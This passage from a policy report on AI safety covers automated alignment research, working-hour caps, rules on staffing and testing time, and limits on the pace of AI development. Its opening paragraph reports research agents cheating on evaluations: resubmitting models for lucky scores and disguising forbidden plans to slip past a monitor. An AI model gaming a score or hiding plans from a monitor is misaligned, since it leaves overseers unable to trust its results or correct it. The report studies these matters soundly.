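Most of the cheating agents had resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. Others imitated the format of a test in their training data or tried to disguise a forbidden plan. The researchers reported none of these attempts as a method. But the 2.4% includes only cheating that the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents were not trying hard to evade it.

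The researchers also tried the approach on a much more capable model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. The model trained on this data scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is encouraging because developers who automate this work will need weaker models to help align stronger ones. However, the early version had already received some alignment training before this, and the audit covered only the ten failures that Sonnet's data was meant to fix.

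Many safety problems have no reliable test that an agent can use to improve its work. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated research on such problems could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if the agents were not sabotaging it. A company could then release a misaligned model, sincerely believing it had solved the problem. Agreement among more agents would not help if they all made the same mistake.

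Harder problems would also bring back the shortage of processors. At $2 an hour, 150 half-hour attempts on one processor cost $150 in total. Some failures may appear only when a model works on a task for days. If each attempt took 1,000 processors a full day, 150 attempts would cost $7.2 million, and a team with only 1,000 processors would need five months to run them. Chen and colleagues expect that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability, on which developers can get feedback more easily.

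## Limits on working hours

Many countries limit working hours to protect health, and some set stricter limits for jobs in which a tired worker could endanger others. General limits do little to restrain frontier AI developers in the United States, where most of the leading ones are headquartered.

### United States law

American employers must normally pay one and a half times the regular rate for each hour above 40 in a week. But federal law does not limit how many hours anyone aged 16 or over can work, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Overtime Pay* page.

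The U.S. overtime rule does not cover most AI researchers. The Congressional Research Service's *The Fair Labor Standards Act (FLSA) Exemption for Executive, Administrative, and Professional* (2026) describes an exemption for professionals whose main work needs advanced scientific knowledge, usually acquired through long specialised study. They must also earn a salary of at least $684 a week, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Salary Levels*. The regulation, published in eCFR, sets an easier test for employees who earn more than $107,432 a year, exempting them if they regularly perform even one duty of an executive, administrator or professional.

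A 2024 rule would have raised these thresholds, but courts struck it down, and in May 2026 the U.S. Department of Labor formally restored the old amounts. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, has its own exemption for software professionals. To qualify in 2026, an employee must earn at least $122,573.13 a year and meet a test of job duties, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Announces 2026 Increase in Computer Professional Exemption Compensation Rate* (2025).

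A researcher who earns $300,000 a year and is exempt from overtime pay is paid the same for a 40-hour week as for a 90-hour one. If overtime pay applied, the extra 50 hours would cost the company about $10,800. A developer that rents 100,000 processors at $2 an hour each spends that much in a little over three minutes. Extending overtime pay to AI researchers would therefore do little to shorten a sprint, although the same expense might change a manager's decision in many other industries.

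### Europe's 48-hour average

The European Union's Working Time Directive (*Directive 2003/88/EC*, 2003) requires member states to limit the working week to an average of 48 hours, including overtime. Workers must also have 11 consecutive hours of rest in every 24 and, normally, a further full day off each week.

Because the limit is an average, it allows short periods of longer hours. Member states can let employers average hours over up to four months, or about 17 weeks. Someone could work the 72-hour 996 schedule for four of those weeks and 40 hours a week for the other thirteen, and still average under 48. The required rest periods limit any single week to about 78 hours, or six 13-hour days, so a 90-hour week would normally be illegal.

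For research and development, member states can relax the rest periods and extend the averaging period to six months, provided workers get equivalent rest later. They can't use this exception to remove the 48-hour average.

A separate exception allows the limit to be removed for people who decide their own hours, such as senior managers. A researcher who chooses both the problem and the timetable might qualify, but a tester who has to finish before a launch date fits this category much less easily, even if nobody tells them when to arrive at the office.

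According to Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, member states can also let individuals agree to work longer. The United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, kept both the 48-hour limit and the opt-out after leaving the EU. The government's guidance, *Maximum weekly working hours*, requires the agreement to be voluntary and in writing, and prohibits employers from dismissing anyone who refuses. Employees who change their minds may have to give as much as three months' notice. A developer could release another model in that time, so someone who cancels the agreement at the start of a sprint could still have to work the longer hours until it ends.

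British employers usually average hours over 17 weeks, but a collective agreement can extend this to 52, according to Acas' *The 48-hour weekly maximum*. An employer could then schedule 13 consecutive 72-hour weeks (a 996 schedule) if everyone worked 40 hours a week for the rest of the year. The average would be within the 48-hour limit, but people would have to wait three months for a chance to recover.

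The UK rule also covers ordinary staff at the UK AI Security Institute, but it does nothing about the tight testing deadlines that some of them find stressful.

### China's ruling against 996

In 2021 China's Supreme People's Court and labour ministry jointly declared 996 illegal (Nolan, 2025, *Some Silicon Valley AI startups are asking employees to adopt China’s outlawed*). They did so by publishing ten overtime disputes as guidance for courts and arbitrators. In one, a courier company had dismissed a new employee for refusing to work 996, and arbitrators ordered it to pay him 8,000 yuan, about $1,200.

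The decision clarified an existing limit in Chinese law, which allows at most 36 hours of overtime a month. A 996 schedule adds 32 hours to a standard 40-hour week, so an employee who starts it on the first Monday of the month reaches the limit on the second Monday.

Enforcement seems weak. Labour inspectors can fine an employer 100 to 500 yuan for each worker who exceeds the limit, so the maximum fine for 1,000 workers would be about $70,000. China's statistics bureau put the average week of employees in companies at 49 hours in 2023, two years after the decision. That average includes factories and shops, so it can't show what happened at AI developers. *Charlie Hustle in the AI industry* (2025), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, offers only anecdotal evidence from its author's former students in China, who still describe constant pressure to work long hours.

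American startups can openly ask for the working hours that China's top court condemned. Nolan reported that Rilla, an AI company in New York, told applicants in its job ads to expect about 70 hours a week. Its head of growth said nearly all of its 80 employees worked 996, meaning 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week.

### OpenAI's proposal for a 32-hour week

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to cap working hours specifically at frontier AI developers. Metz and Ghaffary, in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt to*, describe a July 2026 petition in which employees of nearly a dozen AI companies asked for help to slow AI development if necessary. The article mentions no request about the employees' own hours.

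In an economic policy paper released on 6 April 2026, OpenAI suggested shorter hours for employers in general (Angelo 2026, *Sam Altman’s big pitch to fix the big AI mess sounds like*, Fortune). It asked governments to encourage employers and unions to try a 32-hour, four-day week for a limited time with no loss of pay. Companies would have to keep their output and service at the same level, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Proposes Four-Day Workweek To Harness AI Productivity Gains*. If the trial succeeds, they could make the shorter week permanent or let people save the time as paid leave.

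Cutting the week from 40 hours to 32 without losing output requires people to do 25% more per hour. Someone who works 70 hours would have to do more than twice as much per hour, assuming all 70 were equally productive. A safety team would also have to decide what counts as its output, since it could run the same number of tests but read the results less carefully.

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory", and they do not commit the company to anything. A former employee told the BBC that OpenAI had not tried a four-day week. According to TechSpot, that employee left in 2025, before the paper came out, so a team may have tried one since.

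Altman doubts that AI will lead to shorter hours. In July 2026 he said on a podcast that people would be "much busier" than they had expected after superintelligence arrives, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Sam Altman Says Even the Power of AI Will Never Lead to*. Andersen relays an explanation from Neil Thompson, a researcher at MIT, who told the BBC that new work appears when people have 20% less to do, instead of the four-day week they assume will follow.

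### Caps in other safety-critical jobs

Nuclear plants, airlines and hospitals can't leave it to tired staff to decide when to stop working. The table gives the main American limits, set by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Federal Aviation Administration and the body that accredits doctors' training.

| Job | Longest period of work | Weekly limit | Main rest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant operators and other key staff | 16 hours in any 24 | 72 hours in any seven days | Usually 10 hours between shifts |
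| Passenger airline pilots, in a crew of two | 9 to 14 hours of flight duty | 60 hours of flight duty in any seven days | 10 hours before flight duty |
| Resident doctors, who are training in a speciality | 24 hours, plus up to four for handovers and teaching | 80 hours, averaged over four weeks | One day in seven free, on average |

A 90-hour week would break the limits for nuclear staff and pilots. A resident doctor could work one only if other weeks were shorter. Nuclear staff can work 72 hours in one week but not every week, because they must also have a minimum number of days off or average no more than 54 hours a week over up to six weeks. Pilots have shorter limits when they start at night or fly many legs, to account for when people are tired as well as how long they have worked.

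The nuclear rule has a useful exception for emergencies. A plant can exceed the limits only when necessary to prevent or correct a threat to safety or security. A supervisor must normally assess the worker for fatigue in person first, and the plant must report each year how often it used the exception.

An AI developer with a similar rule could use the emergency exception to call people in at night to stop a model that had broken into another company's computers. It could not use the exception to finish routine tests before a launch, because postponing the launch would remove the threat. Outsiders would need to see how often managers used the exception, because managers might otherwise treat every busy week as an emergency.

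### What happened when doctors worked shorter shifts

Medicine has the best experiments on working hours, because researchers can change doctors' schedules and measure what happens to patients. In an early one, *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors in Intensive Care Units* (2004), Christopher Landrigan, Jeffrey Rothschild and colleagues studied interns (first-year doctors) in two intensive care units at a Boston hospital. The interns worked either a traditional schedule with shifts of 24 hours or more, or a new one with shifts of about 16 hours at most.

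Observers followed the interns at work, and doctors who did not know which schedule an intern was on judged each suspected error. Interns made 136.0 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the traditional schedule, 36% more than the 100.1 on the new one. A companion study of 20 interns found that the new schedule cut their average working week from about 85 hours to 65. They slept almost six hours more a week and had fewer than half as many lapses of attention at night.

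The hospital's new schedule split the work among four interns instead of three, so the trial combined shorter hours with more staff.

Two much larger trials found little benefit to patients from limiting shift length. In the FIRST trial, Karl Bilimoria, Jeanette Chung and colleagues randomly assigned 117 surgical training programmes either to follow the standard limits or to let residents work longer shifts with less rest between them. *National Cluster-Randomized Trial of Duty-Hour Flexibility in Surgical Training* (2016) covers 138,691 patients. About 9.1% died or had serious complications in the programmes that allowed longer shifts, compared with 9.0% in those that followed the standard limits.

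The iCOMPARE trial compared flexible and standard duty-hour rules in 63 internal medicine programmes. *Patient Safety Outcomes under Flexible and Standard Resident Duty-Hour Rules* (Jeffrey Silber, Lisa Bellini and colleagues, 2019) reported that the share of patients who died within 30 days went from 12.6% to 12.5% in the flexible programmes and from 12.7% to 12.2% in the standard ones. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a difference of up to one percentage point, and they concluded that any harm from flexible shifts was within that limit, though the trial does not rule out a smaller harm.

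Neither trial tested the weekly cap, because every programme kept the 80-hour average. Interns in iCOMPARE slept almost as much with flexible shifts (about 6.9 hours a day) as with standard ones (7.0). Senior doctors and nurses can also catch a resident's mistake before it kills a patient, so a trial that measures deaths may miss errors that Landrigan's observers would have recorded.

The ROSTERS trial is the clearest warning about shortening hours without adding people. *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (2020), by Landrigan, Shadab Rahman and colleagues, compared two schedules in six children's intensive care units. Each unit used both schedules in random order, one with shifts of 24 hours or more and the other with shifts of 16 hours or less.

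Residents made serious errors more often on the shorter shifts, at a rate of 97.1 per 1,000 patient-days compared with 79.0 on the longer ones. After adjusting for differences between the units, the researchers estimated an increase of 53%. But each resident looked after more patients on the shorter shifts, 8.8 on average instead of 6.7. When the researchers adjusted for this as well, the shorter schedule was no longer associated with more errors.

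This adjustment is weaker evidence than the random assignment, because the units with heavier workloads may have differed in other ways. Still, it fits the Boston result, in which errors fell when the hospital shortened shifts and added an intern.

Shorter shifts also mean that doctors hand over patients more often, and they may forget to pass something on each time. Amy Starmer, Nancy Spector and colleagues, in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (2014), found that medical errors fell by 23% after nine hospitals trained residents to hand over patients in a standard way. The study compared the same hospitals before and after the training, so other improvements may have contributed. Safety staff who share a long investigation of a model would need a similar routine, including a note of any suspicions the last person had not yet tested.

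A safety team under an hours cap is more like a hospital than an airline if the company fixes the launch date and keeps sending the team work. An airline that runs out of rested pilots has to cancel the flight, but a hospital has to treat the patients who arrive, so its remaining doctors take on more of them. Suppose a safety team can finish 10 reviews a week when everyone works 60 hours, and receives 8 new ones each week. A 48-hour cap could cut its capacity to 8. A backlog left by a busy week would then remain until requests slowed down or the company hired people.

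### Whose hours to cap

The effect of a cap also depends on whether it covers the people who make models more capable. Suppose 20 safety staff each work 60 hours a week and the company releases a new model every ten weeks. They have 12,000 working hours for each model. If a 48-hour cap applies only to them, the total falls to 9,600.

If the cap applies to everyone, new models also take longer to develop. Let *h* be the share of development time that people's work takes up, with computers and AI agents responsible for the rest. The time between models becomes:

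**new interval = old interval × (1 − h + h × old hours / capped hours)**

| Who has a 48-hour cap | Share of development time that depends on people | Weeks between models | Safety staff hours per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Any | 10 | 12,000 |
| Safety staff only | Any | 10 | 9,600 |
| Everyone | 100% | 12.5 | 12,000 |
| Everyone | 50% | 11.25 | 10,800 |
| Everyone | 10% | 10.25 | 9,840 |

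When people do all the development, a company-wide cap on working hours leaves safety staff with the same number of hours for each model, and they are better rested. But the cap barely slows new models if people account for only a tenth of development time, and safety staff then lose almost as many hours per model as they would if it applied to them alone. Anthropic says Claude already leads about a quarter of its AI research and development, though this figure is not a share of development time. If agents continue to take over such work, a cap will slow development less.

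Agents can do safety work too, so total safety work would fall by less than the table suggests. People would still have to choose what to test, check the agents' conclusions and decide whether a model is safe to release. If those tasks already delay the safety team, fewer human hours would slow it further, even if agents run most of the experiments.

The table is also based on the assumption that the last hour of the week is as useful as the first. Pencavel's study of munitions workers gives some reason to doubt this, so cutting a 60-hour week to 48 may reduce output by less than a fifth. A looser cap of 60 hours would be easier to introduce. It would leave many ordinary weeks unchanged but prevent 90-hour sprints, when attention probably suffers most.

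A company could instead cap only the hours of people who build more capable models. If those people did all the development and the safety staff continued to work 60 hours a week, each new model would get 15,000 hours of safety work. But the safety staff would be just as tired, and managers could avoid the cap by moving people to teams labeled as safety teams. Many jobs would also be hard to classify. For example, an engineer who makes training more reliable may help both a safety experiment and the next frontier model.

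Hiring can offset the loss. In the example, the company needs 25 safety staff to work the same total weekly hours under a 48-hour cap as 20 people work at 60 hours each. Newcomers need training, so it should hire them before it introduces the cap. For doctors in training, the EU allowed member states to keep an average limit of 58 hours for three years, 56 for the next two and 52 for any further extension, before the limit of 48 applied. Under those four limits, the safety team would need 21, 22, 24 and 25 people. An AI developer would have to move much faster than the EU did, but it could still wait until new staff are trained before each reduction.

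### Counting a researcher's hours

An hours cap works only if somebody can count the hours. A nuclear operator works only while in the plant, but a safety researcher may think of an experiment while walking home. They may also start a test at 6 p.m. and check it for two minutes at 10 p.m. This check adds little to the weekly total, but it interrupts the evening and may lead to another hour of work.

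Computer records can show when someone logged on or changed some code, but not how long they spent thinking or reading a printed paper. The records can also overstate a person's hours if an AI agent keeps working under that person's account all night. More detailed monitoring might solve some of these problems, but many employees would reasonably object to it, especially those who want to raise a safety concern without their manager knowing.

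When people report their own hours, enforcing a limit depends on them admitting that they broke it. Researchers who love their work or fear a bad performance review may underreport their hours. Violations can be common even when the limit is clear, as they were among resident doctors. Landrigan, Laura Barger and colleagues surveyed interns after the national limits took effect in 2003, and *Interns' Compliance With Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Work-Hour Limits* (2006) reports that 84% had broken them in at least one month of their first year. The interns answered researchers in confidence, and might have reported fewer violations to their hospitals.

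Rest periods are easier to check than total hours. A developer could block each employee's access to work systems for 11 hours every night, except when a named manager declares an incident and records the reason. Researchers could still think about their work, but they could not start experiments or read transcripts. AI agents could keep running under a separate account, provided a rested colleague was on call to stop them.

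## Minimum staffing and minimum testing time

Minimums for staffing and testing time are meant to ensure that enough people test a model and that they have enough days to do it, which a cap on working hours does not ensure. The most detailed attempt to set such minimums for AI is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted its Safety and Security chapter to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act.

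### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. The European Commission says the safety chapter is relevant to only a small number of companies. Its drafters assumed about 5 to 15, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

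A company that signs the chapter agrees that its management will oversee resources "appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models". These include people, money, computing power and access to information, but the Code gives no amounts.

It is more specific about the teams that evaluate models. They must combine technical skill with knowledge of the danger they are testing for. Suitable qualifications include a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field. Teams must have "adequate staffing" and "adequate compute budgets" that allow for long tests, parallel tests and repeats. They also need engineering support to find bugs that could make a model look less capable than it is.

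Evaluators must also have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests competently. The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of a period "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". Because this is only an example, a company can argue for less time on a familiar test, and a regulator can argue for more on a new one.

Twenty business days of work may also involve a much shorter testing window, because designing and debugging count towards the total and a team can do both before a near-final model exists. Suppose a tester who can make 100 runs a day spends half of the 20 days on preparation and analysis. The 1,000 runs made in the other ten days would give a 63% chance of catching a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs. Three days of runs would give a 26% chance.

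The Code also entitles outside evaluators to adequate time, and they would probably benefit the most from that provision. UK AISI had only three working days with an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6.

A minimum testing time can discourage repairs if every change to the model restarts the testing period. A company that found a small flaw near the end of the period would have a reason not to fix it. The Code reduces this problem by letting companies keep the parts of an earlier assessment that still apply.

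### Who signed, and who checks

Signing the Code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed by August 2025, while xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the AI Act, but it can show compliance by other means, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence that a signatory has complied with the Act.

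Signatories must send the Commission's AI Office a report on each new model by the model's release date. The report must describe the resources that internal and external evaluators had. If the AI Office believes a company is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the full one. The interim report must justify the release but need not describe the evaluators' resources, so the office might learn that a team was too small only after the release.

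Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model and order a recall. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission does not approve models before release, and it has not had these powers long enough to show how strictly it will interpret "adequate staffing".

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. The chapter is the only one of the four sets of rules below that gives a figure for testing time.

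| Rules | Minimum staffing | Minimum testing time | Outside scrutiny | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | "Adequate", with no number | 20 business days, as an example | External evaluators, with exceptions | 3% of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act |
| California, SB 53 | None | None | Company discloses how far outsiders were involved | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | None | None | Same as California | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
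| Illinois, SB 315 | None | None | Same disclosure, plus a yearly audit | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |

### Disclosure and audits in three states

The state laws place their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using very large amounts of computing power. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. The California law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires them to describe their approach to using outside testers, but not to give testers a minimum number of days or disclose how many they had.

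The duty to follow a published framework could still set a minimum. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the attorney general can seek a fine from a large developer that breaks its own framework. If a company promised every evaluator 20 business days and gave them five, it could be liable. The safest legal strategy is therefore to promise less. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

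The fines are small compared with the cost of a delay. A developer that rents 100,000 processors at $2 an hour each spends $1 million in five hours. It might worry more about bad publicity than about the fine.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives a new state office the power to make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). It is uncertain whether that power extends to staffing or testing time.

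Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring audits. The state House passed SB 315 110–0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it in July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 to check whether it follows the law. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

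The auditor must also assess the company's "internal controls", including whether it has put senior people in charge and given them enough authority. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that the Act does not define "internal controls". An auditor could reasonably ask whether four people can do the work that a framework describes, but would have no legal minimum to compare that number with.

A state could make it easier to see when a model has had little testing, without setting a minimum. It could require each release report to include the date testers first had access to a near-final model, the number of people who tested it and the hours they worked. Companies would probably object that this reveals their methods, but a date and two totals would reveal very little.

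### What developers promise

In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI promised "sufficient resources" for their safety commitments but did not say how much would be sufficient.

In the October 2024 version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic expected that roughly 5–10% of its employees would need to do security or related work to meet its stronger standard for protecting model weights against theft and misuse. This was a forecast, not a required minimum, and it covered security staff rather than the people who test how a model behaves.

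Some frameworks have set how often to test. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, in 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models each time the effective computing power behind them grew sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning. A schedule like this prevents long gaps between tests but doesn't set a minimum length for each test. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has an internal group review test results before a release, but sets no minimum number of days for the tests or the review.

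Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview a 24-hour alignment review before wide internal use. The 24 hours were both a minimum and a deadline. A minimum alone would have let the reviewers continue on the second day if they still had doubts. The state laws would make such a review binding only if the company also included it in its framework.

### A third of the research budget

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues made the best-known proposal for reserving a fixed share of AI budgets for safety in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Science, 2024). They asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety.

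An allocation of a third of each year's budget would grow with the budget, whereas OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team covered only computing power the company had already secured.

The change would be large. Anthropic spent about 6% of its research computing power on safety work in one week of July 2026. Suppose a company divides its whole research budget in the same way and has 100 units to spend:

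| | Safety | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 6 | 94 | 100 |
| One third, same total budget | 33 | 67 | 100 |
| One third, other research unchanged | 47 | 94 | 141 |

The company would have to cut its other research by 29% if its budget stayed the same, or spend nearly eight times as much on safety to avoid that cut. The rule would either slow the development of more capable models or make it much more expensive, and a company that wants to lead the field has reason to resist both.

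Bengio and his co-authors chose the figure of a third to make safety funding comparable to capabilities funding, not because they had estimated how much safety research is needed. That is a defensible way to set a political goal, but it leaves open whether a tenth would be enough or even half would be too little. "Ethical use" is also broad enough to include work on privacy or fairness that would not help detect a deceptive model.

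Many of the same scientists repeated the demand for one-third in a March 2024 statement from Beijing, issued through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers. In Venice that September, they proposed international funds for safety research that would grow to a significant fraction of global spending on AI research, but they did not name the fraction. No frontier AI developer appears to have publicly adopted the one-third target.

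### Control-room crews at nuclear plants

US nuclear plants must meet minimum staffing levels at all times. For a plant with one reactor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires at least two senior operators and two other operators on site whenever the reactor is running. One senior operator must be in the control room, and a licensed operator must be at the controls. When the reactor is shut down, the minimum drops to one senior operator and one other operator.

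Filling four positions around the clock takes 672 hours of work a week. If each person works 40 hours, the plant needs 17 people, before allowing for holidays, illness and training. If someone unexpectedly doesn't arrive, plants typically have up to two hours to restore the full crew.

Operators must pass written and practical examinations to get a licence for the particular plant, so the plant can't meet this rule by simply giving other employees the title of operator. Nobody issues a comparable licence to people who test or monitor AI models.

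The rule also depends on what the machine is doing, and an AI developer could copy that feature. For example, it could run its most capable agents only while two qualified people who can stop them are on call. If one of them fell ill and nobody could take over within two hours, the company would pause the agents. It could still run less capable models with a smaller crew.

Choosing the minimum number of staff is the harder problem. NuScale wanted small crews for its new reactors, so it tested such crews on demanding emergencies in a simulator. In 2021 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted that three licensed operators could run up to 12 of these reactors from one control room. An AI developer could test its safety team in a similar way, by hiding transcripts of known misbehaviour among ordinary ones and measuring how many the team finds in a normal week. If six reviewers find 70% and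 nine find 95%, the developer has a reason to require nine. The test would not show how well reviewers recognise new kinds of misbehaviour.

### Nurses and patients

A minimum can also grow with the workload. In July 2016 the Australian state of Queensland required general medical and surgical wards in 27 public hospitals to have at least one nurse for every four patients during the day and evening, and one for every seven at night. The ratios were averages for each ward, so an individual nurse could still have more patients.

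Matthew McHugh, Linda Aiken and colleagues compared these hospitals with 28 others in *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation*, published in the Lancet in 2021. They had data on 231,902 patients from before the change and 257,253 from two years after it. In the hospitals with ratios, the odds that a patient died within 30 days fell by 11%. In the other hospitals, the odds rose by 7%, which could have been due to chance.

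Having one fewer patient per nurse was associated with 7% lower odds of death and 7% lower odds of readmission within a week. McHugh and his colleagues estimated that the policy prevented 145 deaths, and that shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved more than twice the cost of the extra nurses.

The state did not choose the hospitals at random, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of the result. The staffing figures came from surveys of nurses and were reliable for only 36 of the 55 hospitals. Still, deaths fell where the rule applied and fell more where staffing improved more, which is good evidence that the extra nurses helped.

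An earlier study of California's ratios, *The effect of a hospital nurse staffing mandate on patient health outcomes* (Andrew Cook, Martin Gaynor and colleagues, 2012), found no such benefit. Hospitals below the new minimum hired more nurses, but their patients' results did not improve more than those at other hospitals. It measured specific complications, such as bedsores, while the Queensland study measured all deaths. A staffing minimum can clearly increase staffing, but the benefit may depend on the previous staffing level and what the extra people do.

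Hospital staffing ratios can be based on the number of patients, but a safety team has no obvious equivalent. If a rule required one reviewer for every 50 transcripts that automated monitors pass to people each week, the developer could halve the number of reviewers it needs by making the monitors less sensitive. A ratio based on the number of agents at work would be harder to manipulate, although one agent may do far more risky work than another.

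### Could companies just relabel jobs?

A developer required to employ a minimum share of safety staff could count people it already has, such as the 150 product engineers whom Anthropic moved to security and related work. Under a spending rule, a company could similarly count a training run as safety research if the run makes a model both more obedient and more useful.

Min Chen and David Grabowski found something similar in nursing homes. Their *Intended and unintended consequences of minimum staffing standards for nursing homes* (2015) examines rules in California and Ohio that set minimum hours of care but treated all direct care staff alike. Total nursing hours per resident rose by about 5%, but the homes relied more on aides, who were cheaper, and less on qualified nurses. They also cut support staff, whom the rules did not count. Serious violations of care standards still fell, so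 residents got some benefit from the rules.

Developers could weaken an AI staffing rule in the same way unless it specified tasks and qualifications. A requirement for "three people who have each built a test for deception" is harder to fake than one for "5% of employees". An auditor could ask a few of those people to show their work from the month before a launch. The EU Code's list of qualifications is a useful start, though a PhD in a relevant subject doesn't prove that someone can find a hidden flaw in a model.

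One way to satisfy the Code is to have risk monitored independently, by a senior executive who does not also run research or product development. This doesn't add testers, but it means their manager won't miss a sales target if they ask for another week of testing.

A company could meet a staffing minimum by changing job titles. A minimum testing time is harder to evade, because anyone can compare the date testing began with the release date. Companies could still begin the testing period with a model that is far from finished, so the rule would need to define how similar the tested and released versions must be and require a shorter final check of anything that changed.

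### Are there enough qualified people?

The EU Code lets a company go without outside evaluators if it searches early and can't find qualified ones, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. The company must then consider the added uncertainty when deciding whether the model is safe enough. The exception is sensible while the field is small, but a company could abuse it by offering low pay or terms that good evaluators refuse.

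Illinois had a similar argument about auditors. CNHI, a newspaper group, reported that John Curran, the Republican leader in the state Senate, saw nothing in an early draft that would stop his next-door neighbour from auditing an AI company. Legislators then added requirements for auditors. A representative of TechNet, an industry group, still objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety.

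By a rough calculation, a strict version of the EU rule would need about 100 outside evaluators, assuming launches are spread evenly over the year. A team that spends 20 business days on each model can test about 12 a year. If ten developers each release six models a year that need a full evaluation, testing all 60 takes five teams. The Code requires every company to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. If each risk needs its own five teams, and each team has five people, the total is 100. Companies that can spend billions on processors could afford to pay 100 specialists, but training them would take time.

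Hiring too quickly could make outside testing worse. If every developer had to add 20 evaluators by January, many would come from METR, Apollo Research and UK AISI, which can't match the companies' salaries. California passed its nurse staffing law in 1999 and did not enforce the ratios until 2004. A five-year delay would be too long for AI developers, but a year's notice and money for training would let the supply of evaluators grow before the rule took effect.

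A longer testing period requires fewer new hires than a minimum staffing rule, because the same team gets more days with each model. This works only if models arrive slowly enough. A team that spends four weeks on each model and receives a new one every three weeks falls about four models behind in a year.

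## Limits on the pace of AI development

A testing team that falls behind can catch up if new models arrive more slowly. Pacing and pauses also help research unrelated to a launch, because they give safety staff more time before a more capable model is built.

### What extra time buys

Some safety work divides easily. Ten people can read 1,000 transcripts in about a tenth of the time that one person needs. Other work, such as a series of experiments that each build on the last, has to happen in order. The length of a project is roughly:

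**weeks needed = weeks of steps in sequence + person-weeks of divisible work / people**

Suppose a project to detect deception has 12 weeks of steps that must happen in order and 400 person-weeks of work that a team can divide.

| People or AI agents | Weeks for divisible work | Total weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 52 |
| 40 | 10 | 22 |
| 100 | 4 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 12.4 |

If a more capable model arrives in 16 weeks, a hundred workers can finish the project first. No number of workers can finish it in ten weeks, because some of the experiments have to run in sequence. Agents may shorten that sequence a little by designing the next experiment in minutes, but they still have to wait for it to run.

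Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argued in a March 2026 essay that time matters even if AI does most of the research. He considers human alignment researchers too scarce and too slow, and strongly favours automating their work. But he argues that at each stage of development, somebody has to learn how to make the next stage safe before it begins, and that AI systems doing this research would need time too.

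AI agents speed up capabilities research as well as safety research. If they make both ten times faster, a stage of AI development that used to last 50 weeks lasts five. Safety researchers then do the same amount of work per stage as before, or less if their experiments are harder to speed up.

According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks AI could bring many rapid advances in pre-training as soon as 2027. He thinks it will probably help with alignment and monitoring too, but not fast enough for safety work to keep up. This is a forecast, though Pachocki can see more of OpenAI's internal progress than almost anyone else.

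Carlsmith's case assumes that people could realistically lose control of very capable AI, and he does not try to persuade readers who reject this. He points out that readers who accept it but rule out any slowdown have no plan for situations in which survival requires slowing down.

### When waiting costs too much

Delay also postpones the benefits of AI, which could include cures for fatal diseases. Carlsmith discusses a 2026 analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considered only the interests of people alive today. Bostrom concluded that they would gain from a delay of at most a few years before superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. The best length of delay in his analysis depends mainly on how fast waiting reduces the danger, even if the danger is very high at first.

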